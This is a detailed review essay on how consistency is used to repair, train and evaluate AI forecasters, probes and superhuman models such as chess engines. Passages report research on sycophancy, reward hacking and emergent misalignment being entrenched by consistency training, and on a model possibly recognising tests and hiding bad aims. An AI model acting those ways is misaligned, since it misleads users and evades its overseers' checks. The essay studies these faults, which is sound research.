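GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer forecasters may have fewer inconsistencies to repair. FutureSearch tested its repairs on nine more recent agents in *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* The same model that measures the agents' inconsistency also makes the repairs. It groups related questions into themes, forms a single view of each theme and revises the forecasts that don't fit that view.

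The repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031. Four of the gains were statistically significant:

| Agent | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 |

Claude Opus 5, the most consistent agent, gained only 0.0003 in accuracy. Across the nine agents, the more the review changed an agent's probabilities, the more accuracy the agent tended to gain (rank correlation of about 0.8). FutureSearch takes this to suggest that repairs recover accuracy lost to inconsistency, so an already consistent agent can improve only with new information about the world.

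On the forecasts that the review changed, the average gain was 0.0048. Comparing this with the gains over all questions implies that the review changed roughly a third of the forecasts. In eight revisions, the reviewing model recorded a different number from the one it reached in its reasoning, usually only the first digit. FutureSearch replaced these with the numbers from the reasoning, and the published scores include the corrections.

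The gains from repair are small next to the differences between models. On FutureSearch's current leaderboard, which uses a larger set of questions, Claude Opus 5 has a Brier score of 0.116 on yes-or-no questions and Claude Sonnet 5 has 0.139. A repair that lowers the score by 0.0031 would close about a seventh of that gap. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* puts the cost of repairing the whole benchmark at a few dollars, compared with a few thousand dollars for the original forecasts. It also reports a gain of 0.0014 for the company's own production system on the first thousand questions.

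All these results come from a benchmark that FutureSearch uses to develop its products, and FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark this way. It treats live tournaments as the real test, but its rankings there reflect the whole system, so they can't show what the repairs contributed.

### Whether the reviewer adds knowledge

The gains don't show that consistency itself made the forecasts more accurate, because the reviewer may also supply facts that the agents overlooked, as in the example of Russia invading Austria. The review can also carry research from one question to another. Each agent reads dozens of web pages per forecast, and a fact found while forecasting a company's revenue may help predict when that company will list on the stock market.

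The pattern of gains doesn't show whether repairs work by removing contradictions. If they do, the least consistent agents should gain most. But those agents are also the least accurate, so they should also gain most from a well-informed reviewer that ignored consistency.

Reviewers can also improve forecasts without comparing different events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an earlier technical report led by one of Yuan's co-authors, tested three reviewers on ForecastBench questions. Each received ten forecasts for the same question.

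| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No reviewer: a single forecast picked at random | 0.1199 |
| Reviewer picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Reviewer reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Reviewer searches the web to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The reviewer that searched the web improved on a single forecast by 6%, more than twice as much as the one that only read the forecasts and wrote its own. It looked for points where the forecasts disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened before, and ran new searches to resolve them. The system used the reviewer's forecast only when the reviewer reported high confidence, and otherwise averaged the ten original forecasts, so averaging may account for part of the gain.

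In this design, the reviewer uses inconsistencies to choose what to investigate, then bases its answer on the new evidence. Engineers do much the same when conflicting readings lead them to inspect a meter. A reviewer that merely compromises between the conflicting forecasts removes the disagreement without finding its cause.

Among published tests, Yuan and colleagues' test of a reviser with ten runs of one question comes closest to separating the effect of knowledge from that of consistency between events. The reviser kept nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. FutureSearch's reviewer might also keep much of its gain if it were given each forecast alone, but the agents and methods differ enough that finding out would require a direct test.

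### One view behind many forecasts

Reconciling every forecast with a single view can also hide uncertainty. FutureSearch's documentation lists stable answers to repeated questions as a benefit of its review. It also warns that later runs are "pulled toward earlier ones" and advises customers to switch the review off when they run a question several times or compare two versions of it. Someone who left it on and got 30% three times might conclude that the evidence was clear, even if independent runs would have given 20%, 30% and 45%. But the service keeps every forecast from before and after the review and tells customers whether the review changed the answer.

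Forecasts can also share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, describes forecasting when Claude Fable would become available again after a US export control. He built the model by hand from 33 linked forecasts. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz suspects a shared error in the reasoning, though he says he may just have been unlucky.

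A consistency check could not have revealed the problem, because the forecasts agreed. If one of the 33 forecasts had assumed that everyone would regain access together, a review that enforces a single view might have changed it to match the others.

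## Training language models to agree with themselves

Repairing a model's forecasts leaves the model unchanged, so each new set of forecasts needs its own repair. Developers can instead train the model to give consistent answers. This doesn't require the correct answers or human ratings that ordinary training needs, so in principle it could continue on questions that no human expert can answer.

### The case for training on consistency

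*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a general argument for this kind of training. Developers usually score each answer separately, which misses some faults. A model may praise an essay when the user sounds proud of it and criticise the same essay when the user sounds doubtful. Each reply seems reasonable alone, and only comparing them reveals sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will remove such faults, because the faults persist even though developers have already used most of the text they can easily get.

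They propose scoring groups of answers together. A consistency function φ takes several related questions x₁ to xₙ with the model's answers y₁ to yₙ, and gives, for example, 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of the proposal, training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here θ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts, and L is an ordinary training objective, such as how well the model reproduces correct answers. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

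Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by replying "I don't know" to everything. Pres and colleagues therefore advise developers to train for consistency and helpfulness together, or to add consistency training at the end with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. That penalty keeps the model close to its old answers, including the wrong ones. Only a term based on correct answers or outcomes trains it to be more accurate. Yuan and colleagues included such a term, the Brier score, in the loss for their reviser.

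One objection is that this only replaces one hard task with another, because someone still has to define φ and collect the related questions. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a correct answer, and that language models can do the judging. They leave open how often consistency training would make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context. But they think a model that explains its own behaviour consistently could be worth some loss of accuracy where mistakes have serious consequences.

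They also discuss the risk that pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and hide bad aims. They respond that a model should be easier to audit if it describes its own behaviour reliably, but that developers would still have to test for deception.

These replies concern whether consistency training is practical and safe, more than whether it makes answers true. One of the paper's own examples shows that these are different questions. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as consistency between a model's stated confidence and its actual performance, but they note that the model can't work out how often it is right, so someone has to supply the correct answers.

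### Searching a model's activations for truth

An influential earlier method used consistency to find out what a model knows without changing the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones. They hoped to find it even when the model's written answers were false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

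1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the statement is true.

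Training the probe requires no correct answers. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" version, the loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part penalises uncertain outputs from the probe and is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero.

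| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so a perfect score doesn't show which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

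The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The most encouraging result came from one model, UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed high, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

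### Other features that fit the same rule

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities would always add up to one and one of them would always be zero, so the loss would be zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and every one has a loss of zero.

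The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, and a weighted sum of activations can't express most of these answer patterns. The result of training depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with probes meant to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

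A more realistic test added a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. This is less surprising than it looks, because the prompt also said that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, which makes her opinion a natural answer. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have tracked only whether "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt.

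In another test, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search reproduced her wrong answers. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

The consistency rule may also have contributed little to the original success. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most without using the rule. Most of the benefit apparently came from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, not from requiring their probabilities to add up to one.

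### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a collection of statements as true or false. The labels must not contradict each other, and the model must also be able to predict each label from all the others. If the correct sums in a list are marked true and the incorrect ones false, a model that can do arithmetic will guess the next label easily. If the marks are haphazard, it won't. The score of a set of labels is

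α × P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label, given the other labels, and I is the number of contradictions. The constant α, usually 50, sets their relative weight.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so a computer searches step by step:

1. It starts with a few statements, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another statement, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
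3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keeps the pair with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, it may still keep the change, but large falls are less likely to survive and the search becomes stricter over time.

The third step removes most of the contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so with α at 50 a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a fall from 90% to 86% in the probability of a single label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

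They then trained Llama models on the finished labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on other labels and with contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Internal coherence | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
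| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

Training on the model's own labels was almost as good as training on correct ones. For the helpfulness task, the test counted the reply that most of four people preferred as correct, so the result shows an advantage over labels from single annotators, not over human judgement in general. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, although their answers were perfectly consistent. Consistency was a very weak requirement there, since it ruled out only judging each of two posts more likely than the other to be by a man.

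Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic model trained to rate answers, so the comparison depends on which answers that model rates highly.

Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability mattered most to these results, and that the logical consistency rules mainly kept the search from giving every statement the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Without these rules, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. The rules were essential on the helpfulness task, because without them the search nearly always did this.

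They also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The labels matched the user's preference no more often than chance. This is hardly a defect in the method, since nothing in the task revealed the preference. But the labels could still have been consistent with each other by following the model's own idea of a good poem, so a user who looked only at the score might have thought the method had worked.

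Mutual predictability partly addresses the objection from Farquhar and colleagues. It rules out arbitrary labels, such as those based on counting letters, if the model can't see the pattern. But the labels could still follow a prominent pattern that differs from the truth. For example, if every label followed Alice's opinion, the model could easily predict each one from the rest.

### Tests without helpful conditions

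Most tests of these methods use convenient data, in which truth is the most noticeable feature, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on correct answers to an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. One of the prompting methods repeatedly relabels examples using the model's earlier labels. In earlier work, its labels were about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization and took much less computation to produce.

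Researchers added a professor's opinion to maths problems to create a feature more noticeable than truth. The professor agreed at random with the right or the wrong solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and unusual verb tenses by less than 2, presumably because these features stand out less to the model.

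Another dataset contained statements by politicians and other public figures, labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, so a user would have received consistent answers about political leaning instead of accuracy.

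Results were mixed when the training data contained unequal numbers of true and false statements. When every maths solution was wrong, contrast-consistent search did at least as well as it did with balanced data, which surprised the researchers, but it did much worse when every solution was right.

The more worrying case used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one (a score called AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The shortage of malicious examples didn't affect this probe because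 it never trained on the commands.

To include questions without right answers, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. They measured how much of the total spread in the scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean a method was equally confident about both. No method reached 60%, including some that judged the maths well.

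They tried two remedies. The first trained a probe on both the consistency rule and correct answers to the easy task. The second combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them tracked the truth, and weighted them by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy task. Both remedies sometimes helped. Combining many probes based on principal component analysis was the only approach that tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But neither remedy scored above 0.75 on the commands when malicious examples were rare or missing, and neither reached 60% on the mixed questions.

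Llama 3.1 is an old model, and some of the tests were artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger models might find it easier to pick out the truth, but also to pick out other people's opinions, and a user who has no correct answers can't check which of the two the labels reflect.

### Errors that never vary

Many tools try to detect a language model's mistakes by running the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that produce no such disagreement. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it, perhaps in other words, in all 15 further attempts with some randomness in the wording. They call all other wrong answers inconsistent errors.

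They counted both types of error on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The models are old and even the largest are small by today's standards, so the trend may not have continued.

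The table shows how well four types of detector separated correct answers from each type of error. The figures are the lowest and highest AUROC across four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
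| Probe trained on known errors | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The detector in the first row fails almost by definition, because it relies on disagreement between repeated answers, and repeated answers to these questions don't disagree. It can even do worse than chance, since models sometimes vary their answers when they are right. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't rely on disagreement and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

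A different model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues ran each question and answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the range of scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Training the probes still requires answers already known to be right or wrong. Models may also share more errors when they forecast, as the nearly identical football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* suggest.

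### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers can also use repeated answers as training data. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced a method in which a model answers a question many times. The method treats the most common answer as correct, even when it is wrong. Each attempt that matches this answer gets a reward of 1 and every other attempt gets 0, and training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Because the method doesn't use the official answers, the model can train on the test questions themselves.

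A simplified example shows when this should work. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of 100 questions and gives one of them 60% of the time. Suppose also that training continues until the model always gives its more common answer, and that training on one question doesn't affect the others.

| Questions on which the favourite is correct | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
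|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 54% | 70% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 of 100 | 48% | 40% |

Training raises accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually right and lowers it if that answer is usually wrong. In the first row, training adds 16 percentage points, but repeated answers, which would have varied on all 100 questions before training, no longer vary on any. The 30 remaining mistakes are all self-consistent errors, which makes them harder to detect.

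In real training, accuracy can rise further than in the example, because a model that gets one problem right may learn something that helps with another. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods can improve a model's reasoning without using correct answers, but that recent studies have also documented failures and collapses.

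One cause is that the most common answer is often wrong on hard problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that counting only the winner discards information. A vote of 9 to 7 gives the winning answer the same reward as a vote of 16 to 0. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often in the next round, which increases its share of the vote.

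Chance can also start this process. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the correct answer will still lose a majority vote among 15 attempts about 21% of the time, and that round of training will push the model toward a wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for the period of training in which correct answers lose their majority, after which training rewards wrong answers instead.

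That paper proposes tracking two figures for each question during training: the share of attempts that match the leading answer, and how often the leading answer has changed in recent rounds. Neither requires knowing the correct answer. They can reveal a close or unstable vote, when it would be sensible to stop or to reward the leading answer less. But a wrong answer that has led from the start with 90% of the vote scores the same on both measures as a correct answer with the same record. More attempts wouldn't help, because they reduce the effect of chance but not the model's tendency to give the wrong answer. *Tool Verification* goes further and proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which can overturn the majority.

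### When training strengthens the fault

Consistency training can also change how a model behaves towards its users. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven types of consistency training and measured whether the bad behaviour became more or less common. In some types, the model picked or revised its own answers and trained on the results. In others, it learned to respond the same way to a neutral prompt and one that invited bad behaviour. One of these, activation consistency training, made the model's activations for the two prompts more alike.

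The four faults were:

- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in a task, for example by writing code that only passes the tests;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general;
- reliance on a misleading clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience;
- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user who gives the wrong greatest common divisor of two numbers.

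| Fault | Share of all runs that reduced it | Average change with activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Misleading clue | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably. The sycophantic models nearly always responded with the same pattern of approval and praise. Reward hacking took many forms, so it was easier to disrupt. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which fits this explanation.

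Part of the effect did not come from consistency. When models trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without comparing or revising answers, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 7.8 points when models revised their answers before training on them. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the rise in sycophancy to choosing and scoring answers. That explanation is incomplete, because revising an answer doesn't involve choosing between several, and the higher-scoring answers usually didn't show much more bad behavior than the others.

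The result also depends on the model's starting point. In the comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in those without earlier training on human feedback, but fell by 0.2 points in those with it. Other researchers had found that training a model to respond similarly to neutral and leading prompts reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain the difference by noting that an ordinary model usually answers neutral prompts soundly, so learning to copy those answers helps. Their own models were already sycophantic, and the answers they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. They recommend correcting such faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

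## Consistency checks on models that outperform humans

Developers can tell when a sycophantic model has endorsed the wrong greatest common divisor because they can calculate the right one. If a model is better than every human at a task, nobody can supply the right answers, and a contradiction between two of its answers may be the only mistake people can see.

Chess engines have long outplayed humans. Even grandmasters often can't tell whether an engine was right to rate a position as slightly better for White, though anyone can see who won the game. Forecasting models may soon outperform humans too.

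### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. In Metaculus contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant, although four professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In another Metaculus contest, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents.

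Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026) also points out that forecasters see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price by more than chance could explain, so anyone who copied it would have done about as well as the best of them.

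AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how far this extends to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, that effect can never be observed.

Recent models' long-range forecasts have no outcomes to check them against. A model released six months ago can't yet have a record of one-year forecasts, and it will be obsolete by the time it has a record of ten-year forecasts.

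### Contradictions in chess engines

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using contradictions to find mistakes by models whose answers humans can't grade. They adapted metamorphic testing, which software engineers use on programs whose correct output they don't know. Each check combines a relation between several questions, which a human can verify, with a relation that the correct answers must then satisfy. For example, if two chess positions are equivalent, they must have the same value. If the questions satisfy the first relation but the model's answers break the second, the model has made a mistake.

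They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
- Exchanging the two sides' positions and the player to move leaves that player's prospects unchanged.
- If a player has only one legal move, the value of the game is the same before and after it.
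- The value should also stay almost the same after the move that the engine itself recommends.

The pawnless positions were computer-generated, and the rest came from master-level games. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount. For rotations and reflections, it uses the largest difference among several versions of each board.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
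|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. For about 180 of the rotated or reflected boards, the difference exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

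Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures on recommended moves, but only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly keeps the boards with the largest contradictions, then changes and combines them. With the engine at a stronger setting, this raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

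They then tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, adjusting the amount of search so that each played about as well as Leela. When the sides were exchanged, the neural-network version had differences above 0.5 in 0.9% of cases, and the version with hand-written rules in 0.2%. Since the two played about equally well, a difference in strength doesn't explain the difference in consistency. The hand-written version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength, and when it searched no more than the other version, its advantage in consistency disappeared.

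### Contradictions in forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023 chess was one of the few fields with superhuman models, so Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on tasks where people can't readily check the answers. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and counted a failure when inconsistency, scored from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
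|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to one | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule, so Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks could keep exposing errors even as models improve greatly. The lack of progress on Bayes' rule supports this, but the high failure rate is partly due to how they measured it. They took the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 0.04 was enough to fail. If a model gives A, B and "B if A" a 0.5 chance each, and "A if B" a 0.6 chance, the two products, which should be equal, are 0.25 and 0.30. The square root of the difference is 0.22, which counts as a failure. The chances of an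 event and its opposite, which should add up to 1, could be off by 0.2, four times the difference in this example, and still pass.

The legal tests used a weaker relation. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 real suspects should get bail, based on the suspect's record. They then asked about ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse.

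The researchers also tested a model that judged whether a case involved a human rights violation, by rewording a single fact in the case. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the verdict. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation", while only 7% changed the other way. As with the chess engine, a deliberate search found problems that random testing mostly missed.

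### Later tests of engines and language models

Not every contradiction points to a fixable fault. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had found many contradictions in Stockfish's evaluations when it searched only ten half-moves ahead. They got similar results under the same conditions. But when Stockfish searched 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real games, its evaluations of equivalent positions almost never differed by more than about a third of a pawn. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the contradictions always disappeared once the engine searched deeply enough.

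They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting a board changes this order, so a search that stops early may have examined different lines of play on each board. When they forced the engine to use matching orders on both boards, most differences disappeared. Martin and colleagues call this "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search. At least one of the two ratings was still inaccurate, but the remedy is a longer search rather than a change to the engine's knowledge of chess.

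Language models do far worse at rating chess positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the ratings were within three pawns of each other, a very generous margin, but no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. These models are about a year old and don't outperform humans at chess, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

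This study shows how easily an evaluator can miss failures. The models often gave no rating for the rotated position, usually because they wrongly declared it illegal. Averaging only the pairs in which both positions received an ordinary rating would have covered as few as 32 of the 500 pairs and ranked the models misleadingly. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the share of all pairs that were consistent.

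### What failed and passed checks prove

Suppose an engine rates two equivalent positions at 0.7 and 0.1. Whatever their true value is, at least one rating is wrong by at least 0.3, half the difference. If ten forecasts should add up to a known total but miss it by 0.5, at least one of them must be off by at least 0.05. Evaluators can calculate these minimum errors without knowing the right answers, even for a model far more capable than they are.

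A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The true value could be 0.7, 0.1 or something else, in which case both ratings are wrong. Checking more relations can help locate the error, as it does when engineers look for a faulty meter, but only if the other answers don't share the error. A failed check also proves there is an error only if the relation being checked is true. A model that gives two "equivalent" questions different answers may be responding to a difference that the evaluator overlooked.

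Passing a check proves much less, because the check measures only the difference between the errors in an engine's ratings of two equivalent positions. It misses any error that is the same in both, such as overvaluing the queen. An engine that overrates both positions by 0.4 passes, while one with errors of 0.1 and −0.1 fails if the threshold is 0.05. An engine that rated every position as even would pass all four chess checks, and a judge who refused bail to everyone would pass the bail check.

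Even the absence of contradictions is hard to establish. If one position in 10,000 produces a severe contradiction, a random test of 1,000 positions will find none about 90% of the time. A larger sample gives a better estimate of how often the engine contradicts itself on similar positions, but an opponent could still steer the game towards the rare positions that produce contradictions.

### Tests derived from theories of rational choice

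Evaluators usually invent checks one at a time, so a model may pass them all and still be inconsistent in some way nobody thought of. Andrews proposes deriving tests from representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain rules if and only if a single objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem does this for probabilities. Andrews adds two theorems about choices, which evaluators could use to test AI agents that spend or invest money.

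The first, Afriat's theorem, concerns purchases at different prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit.

| | Apple price | Pear price | The model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |

On Monday the model could have had Tuesday's basket and $2 left over, so it apparently prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday it shows the opposite preference. No fixed set of preferences that favors more fruit over less can explain both choices. By Afriat's theorem, if a set of choices contains no such cycle of any length, then some fixed set of preferences explains all of them.

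Andrews turns this into a training penalty using an index that counts a comparison only if the rejected basket was cheaper than the chosen one by some margin. The index is set by the smallest margin that removes every cycle. Here the cycle disappears if the evaluator ignores baskets that cost at least 80% of the amount spent, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

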